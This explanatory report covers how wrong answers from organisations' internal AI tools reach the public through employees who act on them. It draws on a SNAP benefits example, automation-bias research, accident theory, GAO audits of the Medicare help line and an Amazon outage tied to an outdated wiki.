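# Indirect harm from internal AI tools that employees act on

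## How a wrong answer inside an organisation reaches the public

An internal AI tool is an AI system that an organisation's staff use but its customers and the public do not. Companies, charities and government departments give employees such tools to search manuals, summarise cases and train new recruits. What employees do after reading the tool's answers affects people outside the organisation. In this report, indirect harm means harm to someone who doesn't use the tool that happens because an employee acted, or failed to act, on its output. Legal definitions differ.

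### A cash gift

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman in the United States is renewing her food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. Her brother has begun sending her $200 a month, and she asks an adviser at a local charity whether she has to put it on the form. The adviser is not sure, so he asks the charity's AI tool and gets the answer that cash gifts from relatives do not count as income. That sounds reasonable to him, and he tells her to leave the money off. She does, and for several months the benefits agency pays her more than the rules allow. When the agency finds out, it asks her to repay the difference, which her household has already spent on food.

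*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives almost this question as an example of what SNAP caseworkers hear. The paper reports that chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT models generally answered it correctly but could also produce the wrong answer, that cash gifts need not be reported.

The rule is easy to get wrong. The federal regulation, *Income and deductions* (eCFR, 2026), counts "all income from whatever source" and then lists the only exceptions. One is money that arrives too irregularly to anticipate, up to $30 a quarter. Connecticut's plain-language version counts a cash gift if the household can anticipate it, but excludes need-based donations from private charities up to $300 a quarter. The federal rule would also have excluded the brother's help if he had paid the rent directly to the landlord with his own money. A manual therefore contains several passages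 that correctly exclude help from relatives or donors, each covering a slightly different kind of payment.

Acting in good faith does not cancel the debt either. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Inadvertent Household Error* provides for claims against households that were overpaid because they misunderstood something or unintentionally gave incomplete information. In Colorado, an overpayment "for any reason", including the agency's own mistakes, leads to a claim, subject to certain thresholds, according to the Colorado Department of Human Services' *Colorado SNAP Claims Handbook* (2025).

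### How the tool arrives at its answer

The charity's tool is a retrieval assistant, an internal AI tool that finds passages in a set of documents and writes an answer from them. Those documents (manuals, policies, wikis and records) are its knowledge base. One current example is the SNAP Policy Navigator, which the nonprofit Code for America is developing with the AI company Anthropic for benefits caseworkers. Its knowledge base includes federal regulations and selections from state manuals, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026).

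Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into short passages and stores them in an index. Each passage is usually indexed by a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages that have similar meanings. When an employee types a question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way, finds the handful of passages whose numbers are closest, and sends them to a language model with the question. The model, a program that produces text word by word from statistical patterns, then writes the answer. A speaker on Caddy, a tool of this kind for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, called the method "relatively straightforward and cost-effective" in *Building Caddy*, published by SCVO, Scotland's umbrella body for voluntary organisations.

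Each step can fail in its own way. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. The search can return a passage that is similar to the right one. In a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's own files, staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions complained of irrelevant results that merely shared a keyword with their request (DWP, 2026). The model can drop a condition or produce a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that has no basis in its sources or in the world. Even if every step works, the answer can be wrong because it came from a stale document, one that was once right and is now out of date but can still be retrieved. For example, SNAP's income limits change every 1 October, so a page of last year's figures is out of date from that day.

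Developers try to prevent these failures. Nava Labs' *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes a retrieval assistant for caseworkers whose knowledge base contains only hand-picked official documents, the same ones the caseworkers trained on. The model is instructed to reply that it does not know if those documents do not contain the answer. Under each answer, the caseworker sees quotations from the source with links. The model indicates only which document and paragraphs it used, and ordinary software copies the text. That should all but rule out invented quotations, although the paragraph can still be the wrong one or out of date.

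A training assistant is an internal AI tool that teaches, coaches or briefs staff on how to do their work. Its software may be much the same as a retrieval assistant's, but its mistakes can reach many more clients. A wrong answer from the retrieval assistant affects the client whose question prompted it, and perhaps a few more if the adviser remembers it. If a training assistant delivers the charity's induction course and teaches recruits that gifts from relatives never count, each recruit may repeat this to every client who asks, for months, without opening the tool again. There will be no log of a wrong answer on the day any given client loses money. A retrieval assistant can also gradually become a training assistant. When SCVO published its account of Caddy in March 2025, Citizens Advice was not using the tool's answers to train advisers, but training was on the project's roadmap, and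 a dashboard already tracked what each adviser asked in order to find gaps in their knowledge.

### Five links between the document and the client

The path in the cash-gift case has five links, and something can stop the error at each.

| Link | What happens in the cash-gift case | What can stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | The manual has correct but scattered passages on gifts, donations and irregular income | A named owner who keeps each document complete and current, and withdraws old versions |
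| Tool's answer | The tool retrieves the passage on charitable donations and applies it to the brother's money | A "don't know" reply when the passages do not fit; exact quotations with links |
| Employee's belief | The adviser finds the answer plausible | His own knowledge; opening the link; asking a colleague |
| Employee's action | He tells the client to leave the money off the form | A house rule that staff confirm eligibility questions in the manual; a supervisor's approval |
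| Effect on the person outside | The agency overpays her and later claims the money back | Questions from the agency at renewal; a prompt correction; an appeal |

Errors can also enter after the tool has answered. The adviser may misread a correct answer, or understand it and explain it badly.

The barriers probably fail together. An adviser who consults the tool because he does not know the rule is poorly placed to judge the reply. A supervisor who looks the matter up in the same outdated manual that the tool used will confirm the mistake. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates as if they were independent would therefore probably understate how many wrong answers get through. If the adviser and the supervisor each miss half of all wrong answers, multiplying gives a quarter, but the true share is likely to be higher.

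Organisations also put the human check at different points. When an adviser asks Caddy a question, the tool drafts a reply from sources such as the government website GOV.UK, and a supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser sees it and speaks to the client. The supervisor can therefore catch a wrong answer before the adviser believes it. Citizens Advice regards this review as a crucial safeguard, but plans to automate it for answers that prove consistently correct, so the human check may not be permanent. A check can also come later, between the employee's decision and its effect on the person, as when a supervisor approves a letter before it goes out.

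Sometimes the employee is the only check on a tool's output. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from the British debt charity Money Advice Trust, describes a pilot of a tool that drafts letters confirming the advice a client has received. Advisers reviewed the drafts. Of more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send unchanged and a further 47% needed edits of two or three minutes at most. The charity finds these figures encouraging, and they may well be, but they are based on what advisers chose to change. A letter whose mistakes an adviser overlooked would be counted as ready to send.

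### What differs from a chatbot that customers use themselves

If the woman had asked a chatbot on the agency's website, she would probably have known she was dealing with a machine. She could have saved its answer, compared it with the form or sent it in with a complaint. Outsiders could also have asked it the same question. Rutgers University describes a study of the chatbots on SNAP websites, and such research needs little more than an internet connection. None of this is possible with an internal tool unless the organisation gives outsiders access to it.

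The client has only the adviser's word. She does not know that a tool was involved, cannot check its answer, and can report only bad advice, if she recognises it as bad. Even a careful organisation may leave her in this position. The principles that Citizens Advice adopted for Caddy, as Stanford Law School lists them, require that clients always speak to a human, that a supervisor reviews every response, that the tool uses only approved sources, and that advisers know when information is AI-generated, but not that clients are told.

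Official records may not help her either. Missouri's cause codes for an inadvertent household error include failure to provide correct or complete information and failure to report a change. Either code would accurately describe the case of the cash gift, but the entry would not mention the adviser or the tool. The opposite mistake could leave even less of a record. If an adviser wrongly tells a client that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and then there is no overpayment, claim or file.

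The employee is also the main reason to think an internal tool might be safer than a public one. Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers rather than clients partly because trained professionals can keep inaccurate or harmful answers from reaching the people they serve. An experienced adviser knows which details matter, can ask whether a client's money comes every month, and may remember that a rule has changed. Nava Labs gives "policy is out-of-date" as an example of the feedback caseworkers can leave under an answer, and few members of the public could give that feedback.

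The adviser also gives the answer an authority it did not have on the screen. When he puts it in his own words, the client doesn't see the link to the manual or any note of caution, and she hears the answer from a professional who deals with these forms every day. According to *Caddy*, a UK government page, advisers in a randomised trial were twice as confident in their responses when they used the tool. That confidence benefits an anxious client if the response is right, but gives her less reason to ask anyone else if it is wrong. Whether staff on balance filter errors or amplify them is an empirical question that depends on how often they catch mistakes.

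### Following the tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own knowledge or other evidence would have led to a better decision. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes an older formal definition that covers two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, as the adviser did, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An adviser makes an omission error, for example, by relying on an AI summary that leaves out a client's disability and so never asking about deductible medical costs.

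This kind of harm is not new. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites research on software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the software's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Like the benefits client, these patients did not use the tool themselves.

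Researchers often want a stricter measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes one that counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the tool's wrong answer. The adviser in the illustration would not be counted, because he had no correct answer to abandon. He would still fall under the broader definition, because he could have opened the manual with one click. The stricter measure therefore misses some indirect harm, since a client can also lose money when an adviser who doesn't know the answer acts on a wrong one.

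Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting a tool's advice when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists possible causes, including overconfidence in one's own ability, memories of the machine's past errors and a general discomfort with automation. Underreliance harms clients too. An adviser who distrusts the tool and tells the woman from memory that gifts never count does her the same damage. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also test whether they leave correct output alone, since staff who rejected everything would catch every error but be no use to anybody.

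Both failures should be measured against how often staff are right without the tool. That baseline can be low. The caseworkers whom Gosciak and colleagues tested without AI help averaged 49% on a set of deliberately hard SNAP questions. Some clients who receive a wrong answer through a tool would therefore have received one anyway. But a higher average can hide new errors. In a hypothetical group of 100 clients, advisers might give the right answer to 50 on their own and to 70 with the tool. That gain of 20 could mean that 28 more clients get correct advice, while 8 who would have had it before no longer do. The organisation has good reason to welcome the overall improvement, but those 8 clients have still suffered indirect harm.

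### How widely staff use such tools

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI in their jobs every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a random sample of workers. Daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries. Almost half of employees (49%) said their organisation had integrated AI.

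Looking things up is one of the main uses of AI at work. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that 52% of employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, and that 49% of those users, or about a quarter of all employees, used it for search or research. This is only a rough guide to the use of retrieval assistants, because it includes people who ask a public chatbot work questions. It also does not measure how many people pass the answers on. One in five employees did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI.

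Some employees do pass AI answers on to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press report on Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old associate at a Home Depot store in Florida. About once an hour, he consults an AI assistant on his own phone to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies he does not know well. His employer's records of AI tools might not include that phone, but the customer is in the same position as the benefits client.

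Figures from single organisations are more exact but harder to generalise. The DWP trial gave Copilot licences to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Among those who answered the survey, 65% used it daily and another 30% weekly, and searching for internal information was among the most common uses. Participants worked in central offices and had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. The department gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres. Use was much lighter in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County, who advise the public directly. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, two of whom work for the tool's developer, reports that about 65% of those with access to the chatbot tried it. They submitted an average of 14 questions each, roughly one a week, and use declined as the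 pilot went on.

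## What research on organisations found about the spread of errors

Staff passed wrong answers to the public long before they could consult language models. Psychologists and sociologists studied how such errors begin and why nobody stops them, mostly by examining past disasters. Auditors tested for errors more directly, by phoning government help lines with questions whose answers they already knew. In this older work, errors follow much the same path from document to employee to client, with a manual or script in place of the AI tool.

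### Mistakes that lie dormant

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, studied accidents at nuclear plants, on ships and on railways. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished operators' errors, which do damage at once, from earlier decisions by designers and managers, whose consequences can take years to appear. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) called the results of such decisions latent conditions and added that the decisions need not be mistaken. For example, a charity might sensibly put all its guidance in one searchable place, and so make every adviser dependent on whoever maintains it.

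Reason pictured an organisation's defences as a row of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice, whether an alarm, a procedure or a trained person, has holes that open, close and move. Normally the next slice stops a hazard that gets through one, and people come to harm only when the holes line up. The barriers in the cash-gift case are such slices. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random, but that assumption fails when the slices depend on a shared tool. If the adviser, the supervisor and the trainer all consult one knowledge base, a wrong passage makes a hole in the same place in all three slices, and the hole stays open until somebody corrects the passage.

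On this account, a faulty knowledge base should produce the same mistake whichever adviser is on duty. Disciplining the adviser who passed it on would achieve little, because the next one will read the same answer.

The 1990 paper includes figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, whose analysts identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. They attributed 52% of the causes to human performance. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43% of that group, or about 22% of all causes. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8%. The analysts started from events, so their figures do not show how many deficient documents did no harm.

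Other research looked at the small lapses that every organisation has, rather than at disasters. Ramanujam (2003), in *The effects of discontinuous change on latent errors in organizations*, defined latent errors as departures from procedures and policies that could have consequences. One example is an adviser who doesn't open the source behind each answer, although a company rule requires it. This usually does no harm, so nobody corrects him. Such lapses are common enough to study without waiting for an accident, and Ramanujam counted them in a financial institution's internal audit data. They increased when the organisation went through abrupt change, and the size of the increase varied with the level of risk in the work. If the same holds elsewhere, employees will check less when an organisation brings in a new tool or when the rules change suddenly, which is also when the tool's documents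 are most likely to be out of date. This is a long extrapolation, because the study covered one institution and did not involve AI.

Defining error as a broken rule also excludes mistakes that no rule covers. Carroll, Goodman and colleagues, in *Organizational Errors*, describe organisational errors as the actions of several people who deviate from the organisation's rules. If the charity has no rule about checking sources, the adviser in the cash-gift case has not broken one. An audit that looked for broken rules would find the office fully compliant, even though it was giving out wrong advice.

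Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied how organisations fail to use information they already have. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three disasters and found a long incubation period before each, in which danger signs accumulated unnoticed. The recurring reasons included rigid beliefs, difficulty in handling information and neglect of complaints from outsiders. In an office with a retrieval assistant, the policy specialist may know that an income limit changed in October, while last year's page is still in the index because nobody told the person who maintains the index. The outsiders in this case are clients. A client who complains of bad advice will name the adviser, and the complaint will probably go to the adviser's manager instead of the document's owner.

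Turner also explained how a small mistake can become a large one. In a passage from his later book, quoted in *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, he says that a disturbance near the "organizing centre" of an institution can produce "a large-scale, but orderly error". The hierarchy carries it outwards through its normal routines. A tool that answers everybody's questions is close to that centre. Staff who consult it conscientiously will repeat its mistakes more consistently, so a wrong answer could lead a well-run office to do more damage than a chaotic one would.

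Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent most of a decade studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls choosing the case as an example of misconduct, because a presidential commission had reported that NASA managers broke the agency's rules. When she examined three of the most controversial episodes, she found that the managers had followed the rules. The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had suffered damage for years. Engineers kept devising fixes, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*), a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

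Her account suggests that staff who occasionally see a tool give an odd answer without consequences will come to regard odd answers as normal. They would also have less evidence to judge by than NASA's engineers, who could at least inspect the boosters after a flight. An adviser may never hear that his client had to repay money eight months later, and will take the silence as a sign that his advice was sound.

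### Explaining after the fact

Reason, Turner and Vaughan all started from disasters, which weakens their theories' power to predict. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in a passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces that investigators examine only the systems that failed, and not those with the same characteristics that did not. Many offices may have an outdated page on gift income and a hurried supervisor but no harmed client, and no inquiry will examine them. The Swiss cheese model also fits every outcome, because whether the holes lined up is judged by whether someone was harmed.

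In 1990 Reason wrote that his idea was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were still too vague. He said it would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only with hindsight. He wanted a set of general warning signs, and then proof that they were associated with higher accident rates across many kinds of system. In a 2000 article he wrote that latent conditions "can be identified and remedied before an adverse event occurs", but he offered no such proof there. Ramanujam's study comes closer because it measured errors before any accident, but it did not measure whether those errors went on to hurt anyone.

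The theories are therefore most useful for identifying what to examine: who owns each document, whether complaints reach that person, and which checks staff have quietly dropped. They can't predict how many clients will get a wrong answer.

### Why a second opinion may catch nothing

A shared error is a mistake that many employees make because they all consult the same source. It is harder to catch than an ordinary error because a colleague who checks the answer against that source will get the same wrong answer. Suppose instead that two advisers each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the second answers every question afresh, he will contradict nine out of ten of the first adviser's mistakes, and both will be wrong on only 1% of questions.

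If both advisers instead repeat whatever one tool tells them, and the tool is wrong on 10% of questions, each adviser is as accurate as before. But they now give the same wrong answers, so a person who asks both can't catch an error by comparing their answers.

Most offices will fall somewhere in between, because staff follow the tool on some questions and use their own knowledge on others. For yes-or-no questions, if each adviser's error rate is p and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). The second adviser contradicts a share of the first one's errors equal to (1 − p)(1 − ρ). With p at 10%:

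| Correlation between the advisers' errors | Questions that both get wrong | Share of the first adviser's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A correlation of one half between two advisers' errors halves the value of the second opinion, even though neither adviser has become less accurate. When they disagree, somebody still has to work out which of them is right.

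A shared tool that is wrong as often as individual advisers misinforms the same number of clients on average, but its errors reach many clients at once. In an office of ten advisers, suppose each hears the same question from ten clients a year. If each adviser independently has a 10% chance of having the rule wrong, then on average one of them misinforms ten clients. There is a 65% chance that at least one adviser is wrong, but anyone who is wrong will almost certainly have colleagues who know the rule, and the discrepancy may come up in conversation. If all ten rely on one tool with a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 90% chance that no client is misinformed and a 10% chance that all 100 are. When the tool is wrong, everyone in the office gives the same answer, so no disagreement prompts anyone to look the rule up.

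Shared tools can still be worth using. If staff are wrong 30% of the time on their own, a tool that is wrong 10% of the time is a great improvement. Two unaided advisers would both be wrong on only 9% of yes-or-no questions, which is slightly better than the tool, but they would disagree on 42%, and few offices could settle that many disagreements correctly. A shared source is also easier to fix, because one correction changes the answer for everyone who looks it up afterwards. The danger is that staff will count a colleague's agreement as a check when the colleague relied on the same source.

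### Test calls to Medicare

In July 2004, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made 420 test calls to 1-800-MEDICARE. This was the public help line for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. In a test call, an evaluator poses as a customer to record what staff tell the public.

GAO's *Medicare* (December 2004) describes the method. Callers asked each of six common questions 70 times, timing the calls to match the help line's usual traffic. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, had confirmed the correct answers. It knew the calls were coming, but not when, or which six of 20 possible questions the callers had picked.

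The help line worked a little like a retrieval assistant, with an employee in place of the language model. The employee listened to the question and typed in keywords, and the software listed prewritten answers, known as scripts. The employee then chose one and read out all or part of it. Employees needed a high-school diploma but no previous knowledge of Medicare, and CMS did not want them to rely on memory alone.

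They answered accurately in 61% of calls and inaccurately in 29%. In the other 10%, callers got no answer, most often because the system had transferred them to another contractor's closed help line or the line went dead.

The content of the scripts was mostly not at fault. The callers' hardest question was whether a woman with three stated sources of income could get a $600 credit towards her prescription drugs. Some kinds of income did not count, but the general script on the credit did not list them and instead referred staff to a second script that did. In 55 of the 70 calls, employees gave the wrong answer, generally because they added up the woman's total income and went no further. Only 14 calls produced the right answer, and one produced no answer. Both scripts and the reference between them were correct, but the design was at fault because it put a rule in one place and its exceptions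 in another, as the SNAP manuals do with gifts.

Errors in the same audit clustered on particular questions. If the 29% error rate had applied evenly, staff would have answered each question wrongly in about 20 of 70 calls, but they answered the credit question wrongly in 55. By contrast, they gave accurate answers in 81% of calls about whether someone with a Medigap policy (private insurance that supplements Medicare) could also have a drug discount card, which a single script answered clearly. Dozens of people who had probably never spoken to one another made the same mistake about the credit, so a caller who doubted the answer and rang back would most likely have heard it again.

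Individual employees made other mistakes. One read that a patient needed adequate "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, to qualify for a power wheelchair, and told the caller that Medicare would pay only if the patient's car had enough trunk space for the chair. Another said that Medicare covered an eye exam except for the "refraction", which was the routine eye exam the caller had asked about, and admitted to not knowing what a refraction was. In 20 calls about whether a husband should enrol in Medicare's Part B, which covers doctors' services, staff replied that this was a personal decision, although a script explained when he could safely wait. CMS and its contractor did not routinely test scripts on staff or callers before using them.

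Training had not prevented any of this. New recruits took two weeks of classes. They had to score at least 90% on a written exam and correctly handle two simulated calls in a row within six attempts. But only 24 of the 52 exam questions required them to find the right script. The exam therefore did little to measure whether they could answer a caller accurately, which GAO considered the best measure of readiness.

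### Why the help line's own figures looked better

The main contractor listened to four calls per employee each month, about the industry norm. In April 2004, a subcontractor's monitoring showed overall accuracy of about 94%. That month, consultants hired by CMS placed 49 test calls about the new drug discount card and the planned drug benefit, and found accuracy between 39% and 69%, depending on the question.

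The two results are not strictly comparable, because the monitoring covered every topic, including easy ones, and an employee could pass with a correct but incomplete answer. A more serious flaw was that the monitoring scored employees and did not record accuracy by question, so a mistake that everybody made would have shown up as scattered, unrelated lapses. Suppose one question accounts for 1% of calls, and 100 employees each have four calls checked in a month. The sample will contain about four calls on that question, probably in four different people's files. Those four people might get some coaching, but nobody would rewrite the script.

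CMS had paid for better measurement before. From January 2002, another contractor placed about 300 test calls a month and scored the answers question by question. The results reached CMS four or five months late, and the project ended in May 2004 for lack of money. CMS acted more quickly on the consultants' 49 calls, which showed that staff were confusing the discount card with the separate drug benefit due in 2006. It added the word "card" or "benefit" to the script titles. About three months later, a few employees were still mixing up the two, and CMS clarified the scripts again.

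Some of the confusion was understandable, because a new law had set off a surge in calls. CMS had expected about 7 million calls in the 2004 fiscal year and received nearly 4 million in May alone, according to Government Executive's *Medicare help line needs improvement, GAO finds* (2004). It had more than doubled its staff in six months to cope. Ramanujam associated this kind of abrupt change with latent errors, though the audit can't show how much of the error rate it caused. GAO recorded that, after the audit, CMS set up a way for employees to suggest improvements to scripts, a committee to review new scripts, and an analysis of trends in its quality checks.

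An earlier effort at the US tax agency suggests that such measures can work. The agency identified which types of question its help line got wrong, gave extra training to the staff who most needed it, and made individual managers responsible for particular tax topics. Accuracy on tax law rose from 79% to 85% in a year, though about one answer in seven was still wrong.

### When there was no script

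Doctors and other providers who bill Medicare had separate call centres, and CMS did not write scripts for their questions. A companion GAO audit, also titled *Medicare* (2004) but published in the summer, reports 300 test calls to 34 of these centres. The callers asked four questions about billing policy, 75 times each. Staff gave correct and complete answers in 12 of the calls (4%), partly correct or incomplete answers in 42%, and incorrect answers in 54%.

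The difference between 4% and 61% suggests that scripts may help, but it doesn't show how much, because the billing questions were harder and several parts of an answer had to be right at once. When the callers asked how to bill for services delivered by therapy students, staff referred them to 13 different sources. Twelve were wrong for the purpose or incomplete. The thirteenth was a question-and-answer document that contained the callers' exact question, followed by only part of the answer. More of the answer appeared earlier in the document, and the rest was on another page under a different question. An employee could find the question, read out the text below it and believe the reply was complete. A retrieval assistant that fetches short passages could make the same mistake, because the passage most similar to the question would be the one with the incomplete answer.

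Staff also tended to replace a specific rule with a general one. Callers asked when Medicare would pay in full for a second operation on the same patient on the same day. Of the employees who answered, 56% left out the exceptions and explained the usual reduced payment, which was accurate but did not answer the question. The provider, and perhaps the patient, would bear the consequences if Medicare then wrongly refused a claim.

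### The government's objections

Two more audits followed in 2006, when Medicare introduced its drug benefit, Part D. For GAO's *Medicare* (2006), auditors made 500 calls to the same help line and got accurate and complete answers in 67% of them. The rate varied by question, from 90% on how to find out whether someone qualified for extra help to 41% on which drug plan would cost a given patient least.

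The White House criticised the audit the next day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2006). It objected that the test callers had no Medicare numbers because they were not real beneficiaries, that the data were three months old, and that the government's own monitoring had found 93% of calls answered accurately. CMS had a narrower complaint about the 100 calls that asked for the cheapest plan. Staff had declined to answer 35 of them without personal details, and CMS thought it misleading to count these against the help line.

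The objection about the numbers matters because test callers who behave unlike real customers can produce failures that real customers would never meet. GAO replied that staff could have found the cheapest plan on Medicare's website without any personal details, and CMS itself said it had told them they were allowed to. The disputed calls also have a limited effect on the result. Overall accuracy rises from 67% to 72% if the 35 calls are left out, and to 74% if they are all counted as correct. Either way, more than a quarter of the calls failed, some of them because nobody answered. The 93% came from a system that monitored the agency's own calls, and the previous audit had shown that such a figure could be far higher than the results of tests on particular questions.

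The other audit covered the private companies that sold the drug plans. GAO's *Medicare Part D* (2006) reports 900 calls to ten of their call centres. Of these, 864 reached an employee, and about a third of those 864 produced accurate and complete answers. At three centres, some employees said company policy forbade them to name the cheapest plan, while colleagues at the same centre readily named it. CMS called GAO's methods inaccurate, incomplete and subjective, although its officials had told the auditors that staff should be able to answer such questions. Customers of these three centres could have discovered the problem by calling again, since they might have received a different answer, but callers with the credit question in 2004 had little chance of discovering the error that way.

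All these percentages are for particular questions at particular times. The auditors chose important topics rather than a random sample of the public's questions, and said that their results did not apply to calls in general. They also did not track whether anyone lost money or went without care because of a wrong answer.

### Copied notes and silent alerts

Copied notes in hospital records are a closer precedent for errors that spread through software. Doctors who use electronic health records can paste yesterday's note into today's and edit it. Wang, Khanna and Najafi, in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), traced the origin of the text in 23,630 hospital notes. In a typical note, the clinician had typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, and the software had automatically imported the rest from elsewhere in the record.

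Copying saves time, and much of what doctors copy is correct. But a wrong diagnosis can pass from note to note until it looks like the settled opinion of several doctors, when only one of them made it. As with the two advisers who used one tool, the apparent agreement comes from a single source, in this case a colleague's old note. A retrieval assistant that searched such a record would find several passages in agreement and might well therefore present the diagnosis with more confidence.

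There is less evidence that copying causes harm than that it happens. In *Types and origins of diagnostic errors in primary care settings* (2013), Singh, Giardina and colleagues reviewed 190 diagnostic errors. Clinicians had pasted in earlier notes in about 7% of the cases, and copying mistakes contributed to the error in roughly a third of those, or 2% to 3% of the total. Reviewers who have only the record may miss some cases, because a copied mistake looks like any other sentence.

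Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors alerts and reminders. Wright and colleagues, in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), describe four failures at a Boston hospital. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the gland. It stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code. A reminder to screen children for lead stopped when someone accidentally edited its rule. In the other two cases, a software upgrade caused many spurious alerts, and a fault in an outside drug database made the system recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one.

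Doctors could see superfluous alerts and complain about them, but missing alerts were much harder to notice, because an absent reminder looks the same whether the patient doesn't need a test or the rule has broken. A doctor who had come to rely on the thyroid reminder could make an omission error without anyone having given her wrong information. In a small survey that accompanied the case studies, 93% of the hospital information chiefs who responded had seen at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year, though these figures leave out malfunctions that nobody discovered.

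### What carries over to AI tools

The 2004 error rates do not apply to current language models. Many of the mistakes came from people who could not find the right script or did not understand it, and current models are good at both tasks. A model would be unlikely to confuse a patient's trunk with a car's, and it could read both scripts on the $600 credit in a second if the search supplied them. If the search returned only the general script, the model would be in the same position as the 55 employees, and it might write a more fluent and convincing wrong answer than they gave.

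Officials could read a script before anyone used it, and every employee who opened it saw the same words. A language model writes each reply afresh, and may answer correctly when an adviser asks about "a gift from a relative" but not when a colleague asks about "money from my client's brother". Officials who approve the documents a model uses have therefore not approved its answers. Errors from one tool will also not always match as exactly as in the two-adviser example. Two employees who word the question differently may get different answers and notice that something is wrong. But they may also get the same wrong answer from the same faulty page, phrased differently, and mistake the different wording for independent confirmation.

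An organisation that grades its advisers one by one can miss an error they all share, whether it comes from a script or a model. To find such errors, it needs to group the answers by question and compare them with a standard that does not come from the tool's own knowledge base. An AI tool could make this work easier if it keeps a log of its questions, passages and replies. An evaluator who places test calls could then match each call to what the employee saw on the screen, and tell whether the tool gave a bad answer or the employee explained a good one badly. The auditors in 2004 could hear only the employee's voice and had to guess which script the employee had opened.

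## What incident reports show

An incident report starts with something that went wrong, or nearly did, which an investigator or journalist then traces back to a document or a tool. Help-line audits differ because the auditors know the right answer before they call. Since 2023, several cases have become public in which an employee acted on a wrong answer from an AI tool or passed it on. Most of the organisations involved accept that the tool's answer was wrong, but few accept that the tool caused what followed.

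### An old wiki page at Amazon

Amazon's retail website and app had several outages within about a week in early March 2026. Amazon said that in one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By that account, the incident followed most of the same path as the cash-gift case, from an outdated document to an employee's action.

The word "inferred" suggests that the bad advice may not have appeared on the page. The tool may have drawn a conclusion from old information, as a new employee might. If so, a colleague who searched the wiki for the advice would not have found it.

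The same statement says that the cause was "unrelated to AI", and Amazon blamed its own systems for letting a "user error" have a broader impact than it should have. This makes sense if "cause" means the weakness that turned one engineer's mistake into an outage, because a limit on how far a single change could spread would have contained the damage wherever the advice came from. But advice that someone followed is normally part of the cause of what happened next, unless they would have done the same without it, and Amazon did not say that the engineer would have.

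Press accounts gave AI a larger role. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises reports by the Financial Times and CNBC. Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing their account details and product prices. An internal document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that a senior vice president had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

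Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. It also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Much of this dispute is about a different kind of failure, in which a model writes faulty software that breaks, which can happen without anyone believing a wrong answer.

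Neither the body of Roytburg's article nor Amazon's statement ties the wiki error to the six-hour failure, though the article's headline connects the old wiki to the website's crash. The error may have caused a much smaller outage. Amazon says only that the outages "varied in impact and duration", so the harm to shoppers from this error is unknown. The company also doesn't say how long the page had been out of date, or whether other engineers had followed the same advice without breaking anything.

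### An unapproved answer at Meta

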